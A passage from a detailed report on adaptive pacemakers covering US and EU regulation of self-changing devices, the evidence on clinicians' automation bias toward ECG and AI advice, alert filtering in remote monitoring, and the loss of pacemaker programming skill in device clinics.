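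However, postponing a test does not make it safe if the baseline programme contains a harmful test, as in the case Johnsrude and Lau describe.

Unlike pulse voltage, some settings have no single safe direction. The best sensitivity, for example, depends on whether the patient has natural beats. The clinician should therefore choose the fallback sensitivity when approving the baseline, and review it if the patient becomes dependent on pacing.

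A changed threshold should also prompt a review of the baseline long before the device has to use it. In this patient, the device could alert the clinic as soon as the measured threshold rose above 0.75 V, because the stored 1.5 V would then be less than twice the threshold. To avoid alerts for small fluctuations, it could wait until the threshold had stayed above 1.0 V for a week. That would still leave a margin of 0.5 V, and the clinician could check the lead and approve a higher baseline voltage before the old one stopped working.

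## What regulators allow a device to change by itself

The maker of an adaptive pacemaker needs a regulator's permission to sell it. After implantation, the pacemaker can lengthen its AV interval from 150 to 170 ms without anyone filing anything, as long as it follows a rule the regulator has reviewed, because it is still the approved product. The maker may need permission again if the rule itself changes.

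### Adjusting a setting or modifying the product

In the United States, pacemakers are in the highest risk class, and each model needs premarket approval from the FDA. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a later change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement, an application to amend the approval. Makers report lesser changes to the FDA periodically.

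An adjustment can be hard to tell from a modification. Medtronic's Rate Profile Optimization already reshapes the curve that turns activity into a pacing rate for each patient. A maker could replace the feature's two adjustable activity levels with a small neural network of 2,000 numbers that a fixed training program updates every night. In both designs, the code stays the same and the stored numbers change.

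The FDA counts the neural network's updates as modifications because its guidance covers AI models that software changes automatically (continuous learning). But the guidance defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Read literally, this definition also covers the two activity levels and even capture management. It sets no threshold for when stored numbers count as a model.

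A more practical test is whether engineers can check every version the device could reach. They can test all 100 versions produced by two activity levels with ten positions each, but not every combination of 2,000 numbers that can change freely.

### The FDA's advice on closed-loop devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives nonbinding advice on devices that measure something in the patient's body and automatically adjust a treatment in response. The notice announcing the 2021 draft, the FDA's *Draft Guidance*, listed pacemakers among the devices that can use this technology. However, only parts of the final version may apply to pacemakers, and an implant's long-term use may raise questions that it does not address.

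Capture management comes close to meeting the definition of a closed loop, because it adjusts the pulse according to the heart's response to earlier pulses. Rate response that uses only an accelerometer probably does not meet it, because the sensor measures movement, which pacing does not control. The FDA invites manufacturers to ask if they are unsure.

Several of its recommendations would have helped with failures described earlier:

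- Makers should limit how much treatment the device delivers and how fast it can change, much like the step and drift limits proposed for the lower rate.
- The device should tell the user when it has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its goal. In the blood-pressure trial by Burnam and colleagues, the software kept asking for a faster rate after reaching 88 beats a minute.
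- Makers should study how control loops affect one another if they run in the same patient. The atrial capture test that stopped ventricular pacing shows why this matters, although it was a test rather than a second control loop.

The FDA also warns that automation can hide a patient's decline by keeping a measurement steady. For example, a pacemaker might lengthen its AV interval as the patient's conduction slowed. The share of paced beats would then stay low even as the heart block got worse.

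The FDA's advice on fallback modes fits implants less well, because much of it assumes that somebody is nearby. If a fallback needs a response from the user, the maker should consider how quickly the user can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. A patient asleep at home has nobody to respond, so the fallback must be safe without a response, at least until the clinic reads the device's alerts. The FDA also recommends that a fallback mode not prevent the user from taking over treatment. Safety Mode does not meet this recommendation because clinicians cannot reprogramme it, though a reasonable defence is that it exists for devices whose main hardware has failed.

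The guidance lists four hazards for people supervising automation: complacency, automation bias, loss of awareness of what the patient and device are doing, and loss of skill. If a maker relies on users to notice a dangerous condition and step in, the FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. For a pacemaker that acts first and reports afterwards, a convincing test would have to include clinics with their usual backlog of alerts, because testing a volunteer reading one report in a quiet room would show very little about how the safeguard works in practice.

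The guidance covers machine learning only briefly. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its training and the patients whose data were used, and that they discuss anything else with the agency.

For technical detail, the FDA relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers that covers fallback modes, logging and usability. The standard probably does not apply to the implant itself, because it supplements IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, which excludes the implantable parts of devices covered by a separate series, ISO 14708. The exclusion does not cover the clinic's external programmer, which is ordinary electrical equipment. A pacemaker manufacturer can still follow the closed-loop standard voluntarily, which would be sensible because the FDA's advice tracks it closely.

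### Change plans approved in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve certain changes before the maker develops them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and can later make the changes in the plan without a supplement. It can also use certain types of supplement to add a plan to a device already on sale. The FDA recommends three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, with its expected effect on performance.
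2. A protocol for making and testing the changes. It covers data management, retraining, performance tests with pass marks set in advance, and the release of updates.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the maker will reduce the risks.

The plan should include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use and should normally leave the approved group of patients unchanged. A maker approved for AV-interval learning in ordinary dual-chamber pacemakers would therefore probably need a new application to extend that learning to CRT.

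A plan must also state whether people or software will carry out each change, and whether the change will be the same in every device. Applied to the AV interval, the possibilities are:

| | Same change in every pacemaker | Different change for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| With human review | The maker retrains the routine on pooled data, tests it and releases an update | The device proposes a new rule for its patient, and a clinician approves it |
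| Automatic | A server retrains the routine and sends it to every device | Each pacemaker retrains itself |

The FDA will consider automatic changes, but regards them as more complex and suggests that makers set firm boundaries for them. It strongly encourages makers to discuss implants and life-sustaining devices with it early. It also warns that, for any device, some changes may not be suitable for a change plan. Its six worked examples include software for ventilator settings but no implant.

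These details come from the December 2024 edition. The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts and also applies to devices that need premarket approval. The FDA has proposed similar plans for devices in general, including those without AI, in a separate draft.

Hodson (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared Heartvue.Proton, which measures the heart on MRI scans, together with a change plan that lets the company improve its models within agreed bounds without a new application each time. This is an easier case than a pacemaker because a qualified physician reviews every result and may catch a bad measurement before it affects treatment. A pacemaker acts on its own output within milliseconds, so its plan would need much stronger automatic checks to make up for the lack of physician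 review.

### What European law requires in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, replaced the earlier directive on active implants. Pacemakers are in its highest risk class. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess them before sale and approve later changes that could affect safety or performance.

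The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in a device that a notified body must assess. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably does not apply to most of today's capture management.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. It does not require a person to approve each action beforehand, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in, could be enough if the oversight is effective.

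Article 14 does not yet apply to pacemakers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to August 2028, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies to a pacemaker containing AI |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 | The Medical Device Regulation, with transitional rules for older models |
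| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first duties, including one on staff knowledge of AI |
| 27 July 2026 | The amended AI Act, with a weaker duty on staff knowledge |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where device law can replace AI Act duties |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties, including Article 14 |

According to the European Commission, the transitional rules for older devices end at the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class. Makers and organisations using AI must now support their staff's learning but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, which is a weak safeguard for a clinic supervising an adaptive implant.

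What Article 14 will require of pacemakers remains unsettled, even with the 2028 date. The European Union has allowed the Commission to limit several duties, including human oversight, where device law already gives equal protection. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act's list of product laws, which would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The July 2026 amendments made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices, which remain under both sets of rules, as the trade association MedTech Europe points out.

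### A pacemaker that keeps learning its AV interval

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a dual-chamber pacemaker that uses its patient's heartbeats to update its rule for the AV interval every week. A clinician sets a range of 120 to 200 ms, and a shield enforces it. Unlike with frozen learning, regulators would have no single finished rule to review.

In the United States, the maker would need premarket approval and, in practice, a change plan. Weekly updates for 10,000 patients would produce 520,000 modifications a year, and no agency could review a supplement for each. The plan would describe the changes as automatic and different for each patient. To keep the changes specific enough to test, the maker might let the device update only five numbers, each within fixed bounds.

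Testing would be the hardest part. The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. That works for an update based on pooled data, but a rule fitted to one heart can't be tested properly on other people's hearts. The pacemaker could set aside some of its own patient's data, but a week of data provides little evidence about rare problems. A week without pacemaker-mediated tachycardia is still compatible with an average of up to about three episodes a week. The maker would therefore need to show before approval, in simulations and trials, that every rule within the bounds is acceptable. It could do this for a rule with five tightly limited numbers, but probably not for a large network.

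A device should never install an update that has failed its test. If it did, the maker would be deviating from its plan, and the FDA could seek to seize the product or obtain an injunction.

The plan should also explain how users will learn about changes. If every weekly update produced a notice, a clinic with 1,700 of these patients would receive about 88,400 a year, too many for staff to read. Notices would be more useful if they were sent only when a patient's pacing had moved a set distance from the baseline programme, but the guidance does not specify how to inform a clinic about thousands of slightly different devices.

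In the European Union, a maker applying in December 2026 would deal mainly with the Medical Device Regulation, which has no provision specific to devices that keep learning. The notified body would have to decide whether approving the learning method also covers every rule the method later produces. It could reasonably decide that it does if the changes are tightly bounded, but another notified body might require a new assessment when the rule changes.

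From August 2028, under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment will not count as a substantial modification, even if the system makes them by learning. This rule resembles the American change plan but gives much less detail about what the maker must submit. The maker might still need the notified body's approval for the same change under device law.

The maker should not be able to avoid the high-risk duties by arguing that the software merely optimises performance. The European Union excluded AI used solely for optimisation unrelated to safety, but it specified that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. A badly chosen AV interval can start a tachycardia or worsen heart failure.

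Article 15 would then require the maker to deal with feedback loops in learning systems. The AV interval could create such a loop. If the device always paces after 150 ms, it never detects the natural beat that would have arrived at 180 ms, so its own pacing makes the patient appear to need pacing. The device would occasionally have to wait longer to check for a natural beat, as existing search routines do, and this carries a small risk of starting an arrhythmia.

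The maker could delay these AI Act duties by launching early. If at least one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before 2 August 2028, the maker can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The European Union does not explain whether learning inside the device counts as a design change. If it doesn't, a learning pacemaker launched in July 2028 could remain exempt from Article 14 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they launched early, but it is unclear whether this includes implants in public hospitals.

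Article 14 would be difficult to apply even to a pacemaker that it plainly covered. Stopping the system can't mean stopping the pacing, so the sensible reading is that a clinician must be able to switch off the learning and return the device to a safe programme. But the article sets no time limit, and without remote reprogramming the clinician would have to wait for the patient to come in. A maker could avoid this wait with a remote command that can only turn learning off and restore the corrected baseline, which would be much safer to allow than full remote reprogramming.

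## Automation bias in doctors who supervise devices

A clinician's power to override a pacemaker protects the patient only if the clinician notices that something is wrong. Automation bias, the habit of giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, makes clinicians less likely to notice. Article 14 of the AI Act will require makers to help supervisors stay aware of this bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers both following a wrong output (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

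Both kinds of error could easily happen in a pacemaker clinic. Suppose a device misreads the capture threshold of a pacemaker-dependent patient and proposes lowering the pulse voltage from 2.5 to 1.2 V. A nurse with 40 reports to clear makes an error of commission by approving the change without opening the recorded heart signal, which would have shown pulses failing to capture.

A nurse can make an error of omission simply by taking a report of a normal battery, lead and threshold as proof that the patient is well paced, since nothing on the screen prompts a further check. That would have been a mistake with the two patients in Choudhury and Bera's pilot study whose pacing pulses no longer captured the bundle. Oversensing can also make a report look better than it should.

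### Electrocardiograms with a wrong computer diagnosis

The closest evidence comes from doctors reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), because most ECG machines print a computer diagnosis beside the trace. In an early experiment in 2003, Tsai and colleagues had 30 residents read 23 ECGs with or without the computer's diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses swayed the residents significantly, according to *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, who later ran a larger experiment in the Czech city of Brno.

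Novotny and colleagues recruited 15 junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other specialties. Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart: once with no suggested diagnosis, once with a single suggestion, and once with four suggestions, one of which was right. Half of the single suggestions were deliberately wrong. The cardiology trainees agreed with 30.7% of these wrong suggestions and the other trainees with 42.3%, but this difference could be due to chance.

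*Automation bias in medicine* (2018), by Bond and others, analyses what appear to be the same 9,000 readings, so it does not count as a second experiment. It reports that a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. The doctors' confidence also became less reliable as a sign of whether they were right, which matters for clinics that rely on staff to ask for help when unsure.

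Automation bias can affect a decision even when the doctor reads the trace correctly. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents a short case and one ECG, which for some residents included a wrong computer reading. The wrong reading had no effect on how the residents interpreted the trace, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. A single ECG is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a pacemaker clinic should check which changes its staff approve, as well as whether they can recognise a failed pulse.

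Similar errors occur in routine care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom ECG software diagnosed with one of these rhythms. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs they did not need.

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automated ECG reports at a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that 104 physicians signed. The physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. Nobody independently established whether the software or the physician was right, so a low rate of changes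 could mean too much trust in the software or fewer needless edits.

The software did especially badly with paced hearts. Physicians deleted pacemaker-related terms from 58.2% of the reports that contained them. Of the 2,036 final reports that included "electronic ventricular pacemaker", 1,826 had the term only because physicians added it. If the physicians were right, anyone who assumed a heart was not paced because the software didn't report it would have missed about nine in ten of these paced rhythms.

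### Experiments with faulty AI advice

Recent experiments use chatbots and image-reading software instead of ECG programs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

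In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states on written cases of sudden breathing failure. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and six with it. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians either to see all the AI's predictions or to have the wrong ones withheld.

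The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes two experiments in breast screening. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the other, ten British readers examined scans that included cancers the AI had missed.

| Experiment | Correct without the AI's error | Correct with it |
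|---|---|---|
| Trial in Pakistan, average over all six cases | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions shown | 62% | 50% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers, wrong suggestion | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers, wrong suggestion | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Breast cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |

In the Pakistani trial, the average difference between the groups was 14 points after statistical adjustment. This understates the effect of bad advice, because half of the cases came with sound advice. If the sound advice helped both groups equally, the loss was about 28 points in the three cases with faulty advice. Every participant had received training, so the trial shows that training does not make doctors immune to automation bias, but not whether it helps.

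Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly from automation bias. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, those with more professional experience relied less on the software. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse.

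Doctors make some of the same mistakes as a machine without seeing its advice, so counting how often they agree with a wrong machine would overstate the bias. To allow for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, generated suggestions in all 260 simulated consultations but showed them in only some. When the suggestion was wrong, the first diagnosis of the 13 family doctors matched it in 55.8% of consultations when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and one of the researchers works for the copilot's maker.

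Doctors also sometimes reject correct advice from AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions, and so reached a wrong diagnosis, in 16% of cases. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, none of five cardiologists consistently accepted the AI's advice, and those who accepted more of it generally became more accurate. A clinic that only warned its staff against trusting the device could therefore lose some of the benefit of its good proposals.

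### What carries over to pacemakers

There seems to be no published study of automation bias in people who programme pacemakers or read their remote reports, though a small one could have been missed. The bias probably affects them too, since it appears in ECG reading, radiology, pathology and general diagnosis. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, and some pacemaker settings are hard to check. A nurse with the patient in the room can check a proposed voltage with a threshold test in a minute or two, but nobody can quickly check whether a patient at home would feel better at 66 beats a minute than at 60.

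The size of the effect does not carry over to clinical use, because the researchers planted errors in about a third to a half of the test cases, far more than a clinic would tolerate in a real product. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a more realistic trial, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%) and pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 of those. Rare errors do less harm in total, but reviewers also get little practice in spotting them.

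A technician who has tested leads for 15 years may well know more about pacing than most physicians do, so the results for nurse practitioners may not mean that the nurses and technicians in a pacemaker clinic are more vulnerable to automation bias than doctors are.

### Alert volume and filters

Reviewers who have too much to read have a strong reason to trust the machine. Mansour (2019) wrote in *Letter from the Editor in Chief* that large backlogs of unchecked device reports were "not unheard of". Much of what reviewers read needs no action. In one heart-failure service, where about 90% of patients had devices that can deliver shocks, unscheduled transmissions led to a change of management in fewer than 2% of patients, according to *Analysis of unscheduled remote monitoring transmissions*. *Patient-initiated transmissions in remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*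 notes that patients start up to 22% of a clinic's transmissions and that most of these need no action.

Implanted heart monitors are the worst source of false alarms. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* reports that each patient's monitor sends about three transmissions a month, or about 1,500 for a clinic with 500 such patients. Between 46% and 86% of the monitors' detections are false, depending on why the patient has the device (*Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*). *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* cites the same range.

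A clinic can reduce the work of reviewing alerts without AI. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Helsinki hospital turned off every alert it considered clinically irrelevant. To check that this was safe, the team reviewed the alerts and alert settings of patients who had died. With this approach, people decide once for each type of alert whether they need to see it.

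AI filters determine separately for each recording whether the clinician sees it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* explains that Medtronic's software hides episodes from the clinician if it classes them as false. A filter for BIOTRONIK monitors hid 42.8% of recordings and cut the estimated annual review time per patient from about 90 minutes to 50 (*Implantable cardiac monitors*).

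Implicity's figure of up to 76% fewer false-positive episodes also concerns monitors, not pacemakers. Hodson takes it from the company's announcement, which relies on two conference abstracts. If 60 of 100 episodes are false and the filter removes 76% of those, about 14 false episodes remain alongside the 40 real ones. The share of false alarms falls from 60% to 26%, which would help staff considerably even if typical results were somewhat worse.

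*A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* describes a similar filter for pacemakers and defibrillators, a research model that sorts episodes of fast atrial activity into true arrhythmias, electrical noise, and far-field oversensing, in which the atrial channel picks up ventricular beats. Accepting only the labels to which the model gave a probability above 95% would remove 91.9% of the sorting work. The model missed 0.7% to 1.1% of true atrial arrhythmias. Its far-field oversensing label was less reliable, and in the worst of four tests it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

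When a filter is used, the clinician has to trust two automated judgements, the device's detection of episodes and the filter's decision about which ones to hide. Staff can question a false alarm because they see it, but an episode that is wrongly hidden never appears on the list they review.

A withheld AI prediction can also influence people who know that it means nothing. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, when the AI withheld a wrong prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model was deferring to them. They had confirmed beforehand that they understood this was not a prediction either way. They still failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI, and accuracy recovered only to 55%. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, although the second group also included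 more physicians.

A clinic could test its filter by having someone read a random sample of hidden episodes. If none of 300 sampled episodes showed a real arrhythmia, the clinic could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all hidden episodes did.

### How many harmful proposals get through

Suppose a clinic follows 1,000 adaptive pacemakers, each of which proposes four changes a year, and 2% of the proposals are harmful. The number of harmful changes that the clinic approves is:

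harmful approvals = proposals × harmful share × (1 − detection rate)

The clinic receives 4,000 proposals a year, of which 80 are harmful. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough guide to the share of harmful proposals a doctor might catch. It reports how often physicians who had first answered a question correctly kept their answer after seeing wrong AI advice. They did so 65% of the time overall, 92% when none of the AI's citations seemed to support its answer, and 35% when at least one did.

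| Share of harmful proposals the reviewer catches | Harmful changes approved per year |
|---|---|
| 0% (approves unread) | 80 |
| 35% | 52 |
| 65% | 28 |
| 92% | 6 |

Reading all the proposals at five minutes each would take 333 hours a year, more than eight working weeks. Only one proposal in 50 would be harmful, so approving proposals without reading them would nearly always seem to work. Halving the number of proposals would halve both the reading time and the number of harmful changes approved, provided the same share were harmful. A device should therefore not propose changes that offer the patient almost no benefit.

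An automatic filter would help with some harmful proposals more than others. Suppose oversensing causes 20 of the 80 harmful proposals. The filter blocks 90% of the other 60 but none of these 20, because it reads the same misleading signal as the device. Suppose also that the reviewer relies on the filter and catches 35% of the harmful proposals that get through, instead of 65%.

| Cause of the harmful proposal | Approved without the filter | Approved with the filter |
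|---|---|---|
| Oversensing | 7 | 13 |
| Anything else | 21 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 17 |

The total falls by more than a third, but approvals caused by oversensing nearly double, and these could make a pacemaker-dependent patient faint. A clinic that tracked only the total would miss this increase and consider the filter a clear success.

### Testing the countermeasures

The results of Chanda and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasons can make its errors more persuasive, although designers often hope that reasons will make errors easier to correct. In their study, 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answers with their sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source did. The numbers are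 small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the AI's better-supported errors may have been more plausible even without the citations. In another experiment, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

There is better evidence for showing doctors the AI's uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped.

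The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other AI models, so it was itself an automated judgement. Three models reading the same noisy pacemaker signal could all give the same mistake a good rating. A pacemaker could more usefully display what it has failed to measure, such as "capture not confirmed for seven days", and show the raw signal beside the proposal.

Requiring doctors to give their own answer first does not remove the bias. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first but still changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, although they also corrected 110 errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned correct first answers at a rate of 7%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study in which participants also answered first, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students.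 *AI Consilium* cites a trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion.

Clinicians who choose a setting before seeing the device's proposal leave a record of each disagreement, which a colleague can review. This would take too long for 4,000 proposals but could be worthwhile for a few risky ones, such as a lower voltage in a pacemaker-dependent patient. In that case, the clinician would first choose a voltage from the threshold trace.

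Offering several options may work better than offering one. In the Brno experiment, junior doctors did better with four suggested diagnoses than with none, and far better than with a single wrong one. However, one of the four was always right, and this round always came last, when the doctors had already read the same ECGs twice. A pacemaker could list the present setting and two alternatives without recommending any of them, but all three could be wrong if the underlying measurement was wrong.

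A clinic could measure its own detection rate by planting test cases, rather than relying on a rate from dermatology. It would mix invented harmful proposals with real ones and count how many of the invented ones its staff rejected. To test for errors of omission, it could also plant reports that flag no problem even though the heart signal shows a missed beat. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If staff catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. The software must make it impossible to send an invented change to a patient's device.

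An independent heart recording can reveal what the pacemaker does not report, as it did with the 25-year-old man's nightly pauses. But a person has to read the recording, because relying on software would mean trusting another machine. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* found mistakes in about 39% of 526 automatic readings.

Clinics would also need to choose which patients to record. If 10 of 1,000 patients had a fault that appeared every night, 24-hour recordings of 50 randomly chosen patients would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10. Clinics would do better to start with pacemaker-dependent patients, whom a missed fault could harm most.

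## Loss of programming skill

A clinician who rejects a pacemaker's proposed setting has to know what to set instead. Some clinicians have lost this skill through disuse after a machine took over the task, which is called deskilling. Others never learned it. A third group knows how to programme a pacemaker, but nobody has told them how a manufacturer's proprietary algorithm works. Practice can restore a lost skill, but clinicians who never learned it need teaching first. Neither practice nor teaching helps much with an algorithm that the teacher does not understand either.

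Most of the public debate is about deskilling. In device clinics, the evidence points mainly to missing training and missing information.

### What clinics know about the algorithms

The doctors in Johnsrude and Lau's case had never known what the atrial test did. To find out how common this was, Foo and Stiles asked company representatives, cardiac physiologists and implanting physicians at busy New Zealand centres, and found that awareness varied. Their survey was informal and included no numbers, so it can't show which group knew least.

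The missing facts are few enough to list on a card. According to Foo and Stiles, MicroPort's devices had no automatic atrial threshold test in 2019. Abbott's devices and some BIOTRONIK and Medtronic models kept pacing both ventricles during the test, while most others paced only the right ventricle.

Knilans, an experienced specialist, thinks that very few physicians understand the details of routines such as capture management. He blames competition between manufacturers, whose algorithms are mostly proprietary and follow no common standard. Even two product lines from one company can solve the same problem differently. This is his judgement, and there seems to be no published test of what doctors or technicians know about pacemaker algorithms. The nearest evidence is on ECG reading, where a systematic review cited in *pECGreview* found gaps at every level of training, even among cardiologists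 and after teaching. But a doctor who reads ECGs well may still not know how a particular device behaves, for example that it runs an atrial test at 1 a.m.

Some doctors have to deal with cardiac devices before they feel trained to. In *“Current training” in Cardiac devices*, 123 British cardiology trainees answered a questionnaire. Depending on the type of device, 45% to 90% had come across a problem with one in the previous six months, and 32% to 78% had been asked to troubleshoot one. Half of the 58 who added comments were unhappy with their training. Only about 15% of the country's trainees replied, and dissatisfied trainees may have been more likely to reply.

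### Settings left as they came

If clinicians lacked programming skill, many pacemakers would probably stay on factory settings. In *Individual programming of current multiprogrammable pacemakers*, Manhart, Öner and colleagues (2018) looked for unchanged settings by reading the devices of people taken to the crematorium in Rostock, Germany, over seven months in 2016. Only two of the 72 pacemakers they could analyse (2.8%) were entirely on factory settings. But among the studied settings that staff could adjust by hand, 49.3% still had their factory values. Staff had changed the lower rate in about half of the devices and had left the ventricular refractory period unchanged in 92%.

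Pulse output was the setting changed most often, in more than 85% of devices. Coates (2000) wrote that clinics usually left the high factory output unchanged, so this looks like progress, although capture management rather than clinics may have made some of the changes.

*Investigation of pacemaker position, lead configuration, and sensitivity setting* analyzed pacemakers from 579 dead patients in Germany. Of 61 devices that used a bipolar lead in unipolar mode, 14 had never been programmed. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the group would include devices that left the factory in unipolar mode and that nobody programmed afterward.

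The largest study, *A call to move away from 'out of the box' programming* (Kamalathasan, Hall and colleagues, 2025), covers 280,250 American patients with CRT defibrillators. Their pacing mode rarely changed over four years. Age explained only 7% of the variation in the upper rate, although the usual formula for maximum heart rate depends on age alone.

None of these studies measured skill. A factory value can be right for the patient, and a clinician who knows how to improve a setting may lack the time to do it. To show a lack of skill, someone has to judge whether the setting was wrong.

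### Company staff at the programmer

At a hospital in Antalya, Turkey, five company representatives followed up patients with implanted devices without a doctor, calling one only when they found a fault or could not solve a problem. A cardiologist took over in September 2013. Üreyen, Baş and colleagues (2017) report in *Should physicians instead of industry representatives be the main actor* that the cardiologist found programming errors in 117 of 246 pacemaker patients (47.6%). Of these 117 patients, 43 had symptoms, and all 43 improved at least partly after reprogramming.

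About 47 of the errors were factory values that nobody had adapted. In 29 patients under 50, the upper rate limit was still 130 beats a minute. The cardiologist reset it to 85% of 220 minus the patient's age, which gives about 162 for a 30-year-old. Twenty-three of these patients were under 35 and could not keep up a jog until the cardiologist raised the limit. Another 18 patients had healthy AV conduction but a factory AV interval so short that the device paced their ventricles needlessly.

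Other errors came from changes to the settings. After alerts for pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, representatives had lengthened the atrial refractory period to 350 ms or more in 14 patients, but only three of the alerts were correct. At 350 ms, with an AV interval of 120 ms, a pacemaker can follow the atria only up to about 128 beats a minute. The representatives knew which setting stops the tachycardia but had not checked whether the patients had it.

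The same cardiologist defined the errors, looked for them, and measured improvement by asking patients what they could do. Nobody checked how many errors a second cardiologist would have found in the first cardiologist's patients. The 47.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much worse the representatives were, but these weaknesses do not easily explain why some young patients could suddenly run.

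Unsupervised follow-up by companies may be rare in richer countries; Üreyen and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% of visits. In *Routine follow-up after pacemaker implantation* (2008), a Dutch study of 4,914 visits, pacemaker technicians working alone did 95% of the reprogramming during follow-up. In clinics like these, technicians' programming skill is most at risk, and a physician who nominally supervises them may have little such skill to lose.

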